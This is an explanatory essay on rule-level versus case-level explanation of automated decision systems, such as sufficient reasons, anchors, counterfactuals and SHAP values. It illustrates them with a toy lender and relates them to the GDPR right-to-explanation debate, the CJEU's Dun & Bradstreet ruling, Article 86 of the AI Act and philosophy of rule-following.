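# Does the rule settle the case, and how many cases reveal the rule? General and individual explanations of decision systems

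## Rules, cases and two kinds of explanation

A decision system is anything that takes facts about a case and returns an outcome, such as a credit-scoring program or a benefits office that works from written criteria. People ask the owners of these systems for two kinds of explanation. A regulator may want to know how the system treats applicants in general, while a rejected applicant usually wants to know why it turned them down.

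Explainable AI, the research field that developed around computer models too intricate to read, calls these two kinds of explanation "global" and "local". *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes global methods as dealing with the behaviour of a model as a whole, and local methods as aiming to explain why the model made a certain prediction for one instance or a group of similar ones. "Rule-level" and "case-level" explanation are plainer names for the same two kinds, and they also fit an office with a rulebook.

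Carrillo and colleagues argue that anyone who can interpret the whole model can explain a single prediction, and that one can also work up from single instances to clusters, then to parts of the model, and finally to the whole. But lawyers disagree about whether European data protection law gives a refused person a right to an explanation of the model or of the individual decision. *Explainable AI techniques* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), a survey from the French data protection authority's research lab, reports that scientists have no agreed standard for a valid explanation.

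### One lender, sixteen applicants

Seen from outside, a decision system is a function that turns each set of facts into one outcome. Two systems that always give the same outcome for the same facts are the same function, however they work inside. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a small university-admissions model that calculates a probability from four yes/no facts about a student and admits anyone who reaches 50%. The paper lists the model's decisions in a table with 16 rows, one for each possible combination of facts, and six of the rows end in admission. A clerk who looked students up in that table would be running the same function without calculating any probabilities.

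An even simpler example is a lender that looks at four yes/no facts about an applicant: high income, low debt, having a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not), and being an existing customer. The lender approves if income is high and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor. Being an existing customer makes no difference, but an outsider can't know that in advance. The four facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different kinds of applicant.

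| Guarantor | Income | Debt | Outcome | Number of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Approved | 8 |
| No | High | Low | Approved | 2 |
| No | High | High | Refused | 2 |
| No | Low | Low | Refused | 2 |
| No | Low | High | Refused | 2 |

So the lender approves ten of the possible applicants and refuses six.

A *complete rule* specifies which outcome the system gives for every possible input. The lender's one-sentence policy is a complete rule, and the table is the same rule in another notation. Much of what is called rule-level explanation is far less complete. Carrillo and colleagues note that, for complex models, global methods commonly provide only an understanding of parts of the model.

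In the toy case, suppose the lender publishes only that everyone with a guarantor gets a loan, and so do one in four of the possible applicants without one. Both statements are true, and together they fairly describe how the system behaves in general. But there are 28 ways to pick two successful applicants from the eight without a guarantor, so 28 different rules fit the summary. An applicant without a guarantor cannot work out from it whether she is one of the two.

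### Explaining one refusal

In one of the six refusals, the applicant has a high income, high debt and no guarantor, and we can assume she is an existing customer. The technical literature contains several forms of case-level explanation that could apply to her refusal, and they differ in substance.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that fixes its outcome whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed. The refused applicant's sufficient reason is high debt and no guarantor. Anyone with both is refused, regardless of income or whether they are a customer. Neither fact is enough alone, because a person with high debt can still have a guarantor, and a person without a guarantor can still have high income and low debt. A decision can have sufficient reasons of different sizes. An applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor has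 two for her approval: high income with low debt, and the guarantor alone. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove that every decision by a yes/no system like this one has at least one sufficient reason, and add that some decisions have a very large number of them.

An *anchor* is a looser version of a sufficient reason. It is a simple condition that the case meets and under which most or all other cases get the same outcome. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the idea, along with two measures for each condition, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the same outcome as the case in hand, and the paper mostly sets the threshold at 95%. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition. For the refused applicant, "no guarantor" covers half of the 16 possible applicants, but the lender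 refuses only six of those eight, so the precision is 75%. Adding "high debt" cuts the coverage to a quarter and raises the precision to 100%, which makes the anchor the same as the sufficient reason.

They can differ. The percentages above treat all 16 kinds of applicant as equally common, though real applicants are not. If only 4% of the people who apply without a guarantor had both high income and low debt, "no guarantor" would reach a precision of 96% by itself. It would then pass as an anchor, and her explanation would not mention her debt, even though the lender's rule had not changed. Ribeiro and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts which loans will go bad, and one of the anchors the method produced was a credit score of 649 or lower. They note that such conditions explain the model's behaviour on only part of the input space.

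A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the case, ideally the one closest to the original, that would have got a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. The appeal is that the explanation covers only how the outcome depends on facts about the applicant, so nobody has to describe the inside of the system.

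The refused applicant has two nearest counterfactuals, each a single change away: the same woman with low debt, and the same woman with a guarantor. Lowering her income or closing her account would not change the decision. The counterfactuals follow from her sufficient reason, because any change that overturns a decision must alter at least one fact in every sufficient reason for it. She has only one sufficient reason, made up of two facts, so changing either is enough. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through this same refusal (without the customer fact) and use the connection to calculate one kind of explanation from the other.

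The two counterfactuals are not equally robust, because a guarantor gets her the loan whatever happens to her other facts, while low debt gets her the loan only as long as her income stays high. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a kind of counterfactual that lists the facts that must stay as they are. The nearest change is also not always the most useful one to hear about. Wachter and colleagues point out that usefulness depends on what the person can change, and some applicants will find a guarantor sooner than they will pay off a debt.

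In practice, many counterfactual explanations do not use the nearest case. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest cases with a different outcome, from weak ones, which are any cases with a different outcome. A low-income stranger with low debt and a guarantor is a weak counterfactual for the refused applicant, because he gets the loan but differs from her in all four facts.

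The remaining two forms apply most naturally to systems that compute a number first and then compare it with a cut-off. Imagine a second lender, who measures income and debt in tens of thousands of pounds and calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

approving anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant earning £50,000 with debts of £40,000 scores 10 − 12 = −2 and gets a refusal.

A *gradient explanation* lists how fast the score changes with each input, measured at one case. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), an early source for the idea, defines a local explanation as the gradient of a class probability at a single data point. For the second lender, the list is +2 for income and −3 for debt, so another £10,000 of debt lowers this applicant's score by three points. The list is the same for every applicant because the formula is linear, but with a curved formula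 it would vary from person to person. If the score moves only in steps, as in a system built from yes/no tests on income and debt, a small change in an input nearly always leaves the score unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

*SHAP values* divide one case's score among its input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average score, which is the best guess for someone about whom nothing is known, and explain the difference between it and the actual score. With a linear formula and unrelated inputs, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between this person's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, for an average score of 3. The refused applicant's income then contributes 2 × (5 − 3) = +4 and her debt contributes −3 × (4 − 1) = −9, so her score is 3 + 4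 − 9 = −2.

We can also compare her with a wealthier group, who on average earn £60,000, owe £40,000 and score 0. Her income then contributes −2 and her debt contributes nothing. Her score and the formula have not changed, but the blame has moved from her debt to her income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue from cases like this that no method for dividing up a score is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports the result should also report the reference point.

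When inputs interact, each one's share depends on the order in which they are revealed, and SHAP values average over all the orders. Under the first lender's rule, if approval counts as 1, refusal counts as 0 and all 16 applicants are equally common, the starting point is the average outcome, 10/16 or 0.625. Learning of the first applicant's high debt before anything else lowers the expected outcome from 0.625 to 0.5. Learning of it last, when her income and lack of a guarantor are already known, lowers it from 0.5 to 0. Averaged over every order, her high debt contributes about −0.29, the missing guarantor about −0.42, her high income about +0.08 and her customer status exactly 0. Together, these account for the drop from the average of 0.625 to her refusal at 0.

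### From rule to case and from cases to rule

With both levels defined, the relation between them splits into two questions, and it helps to keep them well apart.

One kind of question goes from the rule to the case. Someone who knows the complete rule can ask whether each outcome follows from it and, separately, whether the rule *explains* that outcome. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a distinction that goes back to Aristotle, between knowing that something is so and knowing why. It also describes the deductive pattern of explanation, in which what is explained follows from the premises by logical necessity.

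The lender's rule and the applicant's four facts fit that pattern perfectly, because the refusal follows from them. But the refusal also follows from a single row of a 16-row table, the one that reads "high income, high debt, no guarantor, existing customer: refused". An applicant shown only that row would know that the rule leads to her refusal, but not whether her debt or her customer status had counted against her. The full table contains that answer, but someone has to compare rows to find it.

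The other question is how many explained cases it takes to get a usable picture of the system. The number depends on what the picture is for. An auditor who suspects that the lender favours existing customers needs one pair of applicants who differ only in customer status and got different outcomes. An auditor who wants to establish that customer status *never* matters, and who has only the outcomes, has to check all eight pairs that differ only in this way, which means all 16 applicants.

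Inferring a rule from cases is much harder than inferring cases from a rule, and the lending example is small enough to show this by counting. One rule fixes all 16 outcomes. But to an observer who knows nothing about the lender, each of the 16 applicants might get either outcome, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each observed outcome for a new applicant eliminates exactly half of the remaining rules, so *n* outcomes leave 2¹⁶⁻ⁿ. One outcome leaves 32,768 rules, five leave 2,048, ten leave 64, and fifteen still leave two.

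Many of the 64 rules that fit the ten outcomes also differ substantially from the true rule. For each of the six applicants not yet seen, 32 of the rules approve and 32 refuse. The problem is much worse in larger systems. With ten yes/no facts, there are 1,024 possible applicants, and the number of possible rules has 309 digits.

Two things can reduce these numbers. The first is what the observer knows beforehand, which determines the *rule class*, the set of rules the observer considers possible before seeing any case. Shih and colleagues discuss monotone systems, in which a change in the applicant's favour never turns a yes into a no. If the observer is entitled to assume that the lender's system is monotone, and that high income, low debt, a guarantor and an existing account all count in the applicant's favour, the observer starts with 168 possible rules instead of 65,536.

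The explanations themselves also provide information about the lending rule. The bare refusal shows the outcome for only one applicant. The sufficient reason behind it (high debt, no guarantor) determines the outcome for four, and a few well-chosen explanations can determine the whole rule.

Sometimes combining the two reveals the whole rule. Günther and colleagues note that if a score is linear, one gradient and the score at that point determine it everywhere. An outsider who learned that the second lender gave one applicant a score of −2, with a gradient of +2 for income and −3 for debt, could work out every other applicant's score. But the outsider would already have to know that the formula was linear, because a curved formula could have produced the same three numbers.

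## The view that a complete rule settles every case

If a rule gives an outcome for every possible input, it gives one for any particular applicant. Someone who knows the rule and the applicant's details can work out in advance what the system will do with her. Although this seems obvious, two groups of scholars argued about it in 2017 because their readings of a new European law depended on it.

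The law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include the right to have a human step in, to express a view and to contest the decision.

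Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to notify people about the use of their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for this information themselves. All three use the same words to require an organisation that makes automated decisions of this kind to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Only Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, explicitly mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

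### Explaining the system or explaining the decision

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a technical audience that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and journalists and government bodies made the same claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, set out to show that it was wrong. (Wachter and Mittelstadt also co-wrote the paper on counterfactual explanations discussed above.)

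They began by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* covers the general logic of a system, such as its criteria or decision trees. An explanation of a *specific decision* covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one outcome, such as the weighting of features, "machine-defined case-specific decision rules" and information about reference groups. This distinction is close to the one between rule-level and case-level explanation.

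They then distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. They held that an explanation given before can only be about system functionality, because nobody can know the rationale of a decision that has not happened yet. In their example, a credit-scoring company can describe the types of data it looks at, what the score is for, and how lenders may use it to set interest rates before it scores anyone. After it has scored a particular woman, it can also tell her what she scored, which of her data it considered and how much weight they carried.

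Wachter and colleagues searched the GDPR for a duty to explain individual decisions after they are made. They found none in Article 22, whose list of safeguards does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does include one, but recitals are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule.

The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final text did so. The paper concludes that the legislators left the right out of Article 22 on purpose. It adds that because regulators can fine companies for breaching their duties, the law has to make those duties clear beforehand.

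Articles 13 and 14 fail for a different reason. They require an organisation to notify people around the time it obtains their data, before it makes any decision, so on this account the notice can only describe the system in general.

Article 15 is harder to dismiss because a person can use it at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues answer that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, which would be odd wording for a decision already made. They also relied on how German and Austrian law had treated a similar right under the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 directive.

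They concluded that the GDPR grants a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, but no right to an explanation of any single decision. They warned that the law risked being "toothless" and recommended changes to it. They also accepted that courts might one day interpret the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires as including a right to explanation.

They also concede in their paper that if a model is simple or linear and its owner discloses it fully, people can in principle predict the rationale of a specific decision before anyone makes it. So the claim that advance explanations can only be general has to rest on models that use what they call "complex probabilistic analytics".

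### The reply from determinism

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought that this claim misunderstood the technology. A machine-learning system finds patterns in training data and builds a model from them. Given a new input, the model returns a result, such as a category or a probability. The finished model does not behave randomly, even if chance played a part in building it or its output is a probability. A model that puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% will do so every time it gets the same data, unless somebody changes the model.

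They infer that, in many systems, "a complete system-level explanation tells you everything about specific cases". Anyone who can explain how the system works should therefore be able to explain a specific decision, given the input data. They acknowledge that many machine-learning systems cannot be explained at either level, but they deny that complexity gives any general reason to expect that a system can be explained when its individual decisions cannot.

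They also deny that there are any "case-specific decision rules". They write that "the model is the model", meaning that the same rules and weights decide every case.

Taken literally, this is right. The lender from the previous section has no special rule for the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor. But Wachter and colleagues may have meant something more modest. "We refuse anyone with high debt and no guarantor" is a rule of a sort, and it applies to her but not to most other applicants. That rule is just her sufficient reason, which follows from the lender's one-sentence policy and adds nothing to it. Weights are similar. A scoring formula has the same coefficients for everybody, and anyone with the formula, the inputs and a reference point can calculate what each input contributed to one person's score.

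The same reasoning applies to timing. An organisation can run someone's data through its model before it issues any decision, so it can also explain the result in advance. Selbst and Powles point out that the applicant could even do this herself if she had the model, because she has her own data or can request them. They admit that trade secrecy could prevent her from getting the model.

They qualify the claim, saying that it holds "in many systems" and that models are "generally" deterministic. They explain in a footnote that they chose "generally" because, although the machine-learning models of the time were all ultimately deterministic as far as they knew, they could not be sure about every system, and somebody might yet find a use for randomised outputs.

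### The argument as a derivation

The reasoning needs four premises, and Selbst and Powles mention or imply all of them.

1. *The rule is complete.* It assigns an outcome to every possible input.
2. *We know the inputs.* We have the facts about this case as the system received them.
3. *The system is deterministic.* One version of it always returns the same outcome for the same input.
4. *The version is the one used.* The rule correctly describes the version of the system that decided this case.

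Therefore, the outcome of this case is the one that the rule assigns to its inputs.

Let *f* be the rule and *a* the facts about the applicant. Because the system is deterministic, the version that decided her case is a function, *s*, and her outcome was *s*(*a*). The rule covers every input and describes that version correctly, so *f* = *s*. Her outcome was therefore *f*(*a*), which we can calculate without querying the system.

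In the lending example, we assume that the lender recorded the refused applicant's facts correctly and applied this policy, not last year's. Her debt is high, so she doesn't meet the condition "high income and low debt". She also has no guarantor. The policy approves applicants only if they meet one of these two conditions, so the lender must have refused her.

The applicant could work this out before she applies. She could also work it out again as if her debt were paid off, and find that the lender would approve her.

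The applicant can therefore work out more than the outcome from the premises. By comparing rows of the 16-row table, she can find her sufficient reason and both of her nearest counterfactuals, though this may be harder in a large system. Anchors and SHAP values, however, require information that the rule does not contain, either figures on how common each kind of applicant is or a group to compare her with.

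We therefore cannot learn quite "everything" about a case from a complete rule, if everything includes those explanations. Wachter and colleagues listed information about reference groups among the things an explanation of a specific decision might contain. The reply to them covers the decision rules and weights on that list but does not address reference groups separately.

None of this affects the outcome. The derivation is valid, so anyone who thinks a known rule can leave an outcome open must reject at least one of the four premises.

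### When the explanation is only partial

Lenders do not usually give customers a complete rule, and neither side in the dispute believed that the GDPR required them to. The GDPR requires "meaningful information", which can be much less. The derivation cannot settle the legal question by itself, because a partial description of a system may not determine the outcome of a case. For example, the lender's statement that it approves everyone with a guarantor and one in four of the rest did not determine whether a particular applicant without a guarantor would be approved.

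Selbst and Powles define information as meaningful if it enables the person to do something with it, and at a minimum to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. She has to understand the decision well enough to judge, for instance, whether she has a claim for discrimination. They argue that it is hard to see how an explanation of the system could meet this test without telling her something meaningful about her own case.

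Of the candidates they consider, a bare list of the features in a model would let her check for some errors but would not explain much. A decision tree she could understand would also show her which branch applied to her.

A more promising candidate is a measure of each feature's average importance, which an outsider can get by testing the system repeatedly. They accept that such averages explain a good deal to a typical person, but say the averages explain "nothing at all" to an outlier. The right to meaningful information belongs to each individual, so the outlier's right is not met just because most other people found the averages helpful.

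The lending rule shows how this can happen. When one fact is changed at a time for each of the 16 kinds of applicant, gaining or losing a guarantor changes the outcome for 12 of them. A change in income does so for only four, as does a change in debt. On average, then, having a guarantor is by far the most important fact. But an applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor gets her loan, and adding a guarantor would not change that. Her approval depends entirely on her income and debt, even though both matter much less on average.

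Selbst and Powles can imagine only one other kind of system that would allow a general explanation but not a specific one, which is a system with a random step. Suppose the lender held a draw among applicants with high debt and no guarantor, and gave loans to one in ten. An applicant who lost could not get an explanation of why she had lost, but Selbst and Powles reply that this is because "there is nothing to explain", since the system rolls a virtual die. If the description of the draw was meaningful to her before the roll, it is still meaningful afterwards.

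That reply protects their reading of the GDPR, but it gives up part of the derivation. When the system includes a random draw, the rule and the applicant's facts yield a one-in-ten chance of approval rather than an outcome.

The appeal to a definition is also weaker than the argument from determinism. Wachter and colleagues agreed that the information should help people check whether an organisation is processing their data lawfully. A general description can partly serve that purpose without settling anyone's case. Selbst and Powles stay neutral on whether the GDPR requires an explanation tailored to each person, but they reject a reading on which information counts as meaningful if it merely stops people from feeling powerless. They call that an "autonomy placebo".

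### What the Court of Justice decided

The question took years to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means. In December 2023, the court first ruled on a related question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes the judgment as a broad reading of Article 22, under which an automated credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to do business with someone. But the judgment did not determine how much information the person could demand.

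That came in February 2025, with the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost. Yet it had told CK little more than her score and the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit standing was very good.

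CK tried to enforce the ruling, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list comes close to the premises of the derivation. The expert said CK should get the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. She should also get a list of scores the agency had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the accuracy of the agency's account.

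The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court added that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

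The judgment goes against Wachter and colleagues on the legal question. They had argued that Article 15 covers only the general functioning of a system, but the Court read it as covering the individual result as well. Draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities in 2017 had also described Article 15 as a more general form of oversight. Wachter and colleagues were right that Recital 71 is not binding, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

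Much of the Court's reasoning resembles Selbst and Powles's. They had compared the word "meaningful" in several languages and found that it can suggest usefulness, reliability or intelligibility. The Court made a similar comparison and treated the different senses as complementary. It also held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which is very nearly the functional test Selbst and Powles had proposed.

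The dispute about timing is less clearly settled. The Court agreed with both sides that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but it was answering questions about Article 15. It did not specify what an organisation must tell people about individual outcomes before those outcomes exist.

The judgment establishes that a formula can fix CK's score exactly and still not count as an explanation in law, so a lender cannot meet its duty by publishing a complicated rule and leaving its customers to do the arithmetic. Selbst and Powles could accept this, since they wanted information that people without technical expertise could use. The judgment does not discuss determinism or rule on whether a complete rule settles a case.

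The facts of the case also show why it matters that the principles were "actually applied". The agency described a calculation with equal weighting and a good result, but the phone operator acted on a profile with a bad result. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish what had happened. If there were two calculations, CK could have known every detail of the equal-weighting one and still derived the wrong outcome, because the other one decided her case. The CJEU held that the agency would then have to explain the difference.

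The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Judges and regulators may therefore often be better placed than the person concerned to derive the decision from the rule. She has a separate right to her own data, but may receive only a plain-language account of the rule.

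### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, also contains a "right to explanation of individual decision-making" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

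This wording fits the categories of Wachter and colleagues well. It concerns a decision already made, treats explaining that decision as a separate duty, and puts the right in a binding article, where they said such a right would have to be. But it does not show that they were right about the GDPR, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contributor to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and may have limited practical effect.

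Article 86 is likely to extend coverage mainly to decisions in which people play a real part. The GDPR provisions cover decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 requires only that someone decided on the basis of a system's output. When a person makes the decision, the model's complete rule determines the output but not necessarily the decision. If a loan officer looks at a score and then uses her own judgement, a rule that settled the applicant's case would also have to account for how the officer decides, and she may not follow a rule.

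The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 gives Selbst and Powles some support, because it allows flexibility in the form of an explanation, as they had urged. Like the judgment, Article 86 does not address their central claim. It does not depend on whether models are deterministic, and it does not require anyone to disclose a complete rule.

Article 86 formally applies already, but it probably has no practical effect yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms. In July 2026, however, the EU adopted amendments, available on its legal database EUR-Lex, that postpone several sections on high-risk systems, including the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

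While the amendments were still a proposal, the European Commission told member states in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect until the law counted some systems as high-risk. On that reading, nobody can use the right before December 2027.

The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly, and gives systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. If a private lender uses an unchanged scoring model from 2026 to turn someone down in 2028, that person would probably still have to rely on the GDPR.

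## Reasons to think a known rule can leave a case open

To derive an outcome from a complete rule, one also needs the right inputs, a deterministic system and the right version of the rule. In real lending any of these can be missing, and the rule that people can read is rarely complete. Other critics accept that the outcome follows from the rule, but deny that deriving it is the same as explaining it.

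### Gaps in the derivation

Most published rules are summaries, and a summary can leave a case open. For example, the lender's statement that it approves one in four applicants without a guarantor left a case open. The lender could fix this by publishing its actual policy, which is only a sentence long. Defenders of the derivation can accept this objection, since they never claimed that summaries settle cases.

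Someone who knows the complete rule can still predict the wrong decision if the decision-maker's inputs are wrong. An applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor qualifies for a loan. But if a credit agency confuses her with a namesake and reports high debt, the lender will refuse her. She will wrongly predict approval if she applies the rule to her true facts, because the lender applies it to the data in its file. Once she sees the file, she can derive the refusal and show that it rests on a mistake.

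If facts can be missing from an application, the lender's rule is incomplete until it includes an instruction for blanks. A program might treat a blank debt field as no debt, treat it as high debt, or pass the application to staff. When each of the four facts can be yes, no or blank, there are 81 possible files instead of 16. The one-sentence policy leaves 33 of them open because their outcome depends on the missing facts.

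If a rule includes a random step, the same facts can lead to different outcomes. Most programs that need chance use a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence with no visible pattern. If the lender uses one and keeps the seed, the rule, the applicant's facts and the seed together determine the outcome. But the seed is not a fact about her, and she could not have known it when she applied. Some machines use physical noise instead, so there is no seed to keep, and even the complete rule gives only the probability of each outcome.

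Language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, routinely use such draws. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A lender that submits the same application to the same model twice can therefore get a yes and then a no. An operator can turn off the random selection and have the software always take the most probable fragment. Even then, repeated runs on the same hardware sometimes give different results because of differences in rounding.

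Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the total. The second lender's formula is 2 × income − 3 × debt, in tens of thousands of pounds, with a pass mark of zero. In exact arithmetic, an applicant who earns £9,000 and has debts of £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000 scores 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 0, which is just enough to pass. If a program using the standard 64-bit format adds her debts from smallest to largest, it gets 0.6000000000000001, and she fails with a score slightly below zero. If it adds them from largest to smallest, it gets 0.6, but another rounding error then lifts her score slightly above zero, and she passes.

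Chips that do many additions at once do not always add in the same order, which can slightly change the result. In a language model, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two text fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Engineers can fix the order, though this usually makes the model slower, and a full enough rule would specify it.

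Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations, using weights learned from data. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that nobody can find deterministic laws linking a network's inputs to its outputs, partly because repeating the sampling might produce a different decision. For example, if a bank trains a fairly accurate system on features such as income, age and credit history, Páez sees no guarantee that the same inputs will produce the same predictions.

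The procedure for training a model can leave a case open. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that are equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. Once the weights are fixed, though, each network gives an applicant the same score every time, apart from the effects of sampling and rounding.

Retraining a model replaces its rule, just as a change of policy does. Suppose that last year the lender refused everyone without a guarantor. Last year's policy and this year's would both refuse an applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor. If she were shown last year's policy by mistake, she would not notice the error, and she would wrongly conclude that her debt had made no difference. The lender can prevent this by recording which version decided each case, but if the system adjusts itself after every application, the lender would have to store one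 version per applicant.

Gaps left by human discretion are harder to fill. A lender's policy might refuse people with high debt and no guarantor "unless the loan officer sees good reason to approve". This policy covers every case on paper, but the outcome depends on the officer. We could count the officer's verdict as another input, but the derivation would then be trivial, because the verdict is the outcome. If the officer always approves people who have held the same job for ten years, an observer could eventually learn that habit and add it to the rule, but if the officer has no such habit, no complete rule exists.

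### Judging what falls under a rule

Even an officer with no discretion has to recognise which applicants fit the rule's conditions. *Kant's Theory of Taste* (Allison, 2001) sets out Immanuel Kant's argument that logic cannot supply a further rule for doing this. If we needed a second rule to tell us when to apply the first, we would need a third to tell us when to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point a person simply has to see that the case fits. Kant called judgement, the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule, a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught". He made an exception for a few very basic concepts, such as cause, but not for ordinary ones such as "high income".

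In 1905 the US Supreme Court judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases". He was dissenting in *Lochner v. New York*, in which the Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, point out that all the justices agreed on the general principle that a state could restrict contracts if this really promoted health, safety or morality. They split five to four in applying it to bakers.

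A principle that loose is far from a complete rule, so *Lochner* does not show that judges with a complete rule would still have disagreed. Holmes also thought general propositions could be useful. Two sentences later, he wrote that the one he was relying on would "carry us far toward the end".

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart traced the difficulty to language. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that situations do not come to us already "labelled as instances of the general rule". But he also thought some cases were plain, such as whether a car is a vehicle.

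Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reports that Hart thought such a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. In 1958 Lon Fuller replied with the example of a truck, in perfect working order, that stands in the park as a memorial. Most people would call it a vehicle, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban was for. He was disputing the core, since he would presumably have accepted that some cases are uncertain. Schauer describes Fuller's view as being that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

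Hart called this feature of language "open texture", an idea he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann on gold. We define gold well enough to distinguish it from certain other metals, which is all we need for now, and overlook the directions in which we have not defined it. Waismann contrasted empirical concepts like gold with mathematical concepts, whose texture is closed.

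Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a puzzle that seems to threaten even closed rules. Section 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* presents it as a paradox: a rule could not determine any course of action, because "every course of action can be brought into accord with the rule". If we need an interpretation to know what a rule requires, we will need another to know what the interpretation requires, and we end up placing "one interpretation behind another". Wittgenstein thought that this reasoning rested on a misunderstanding. There has to be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and people show that they have it when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. (Saul Kripke later drew a more sceptical argument from the passage.)

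A running program avoids the regress in one respect, because its instructions cause changes in a machine without being interpreted. If the four fields contain "high income, high debt, no guarantor, existing customer", the output is a refusal, and Fuller's question about purpose does not change it. Similarly, an automatic barrier that stays shut for anything over a tonne would keep the memorial truck out of the park. We could predict this with confidence and still not know whether the people who banned vehicles meant to ban this one. Even when we can derive what a system will do, we still have to ask whether the policy requires it.

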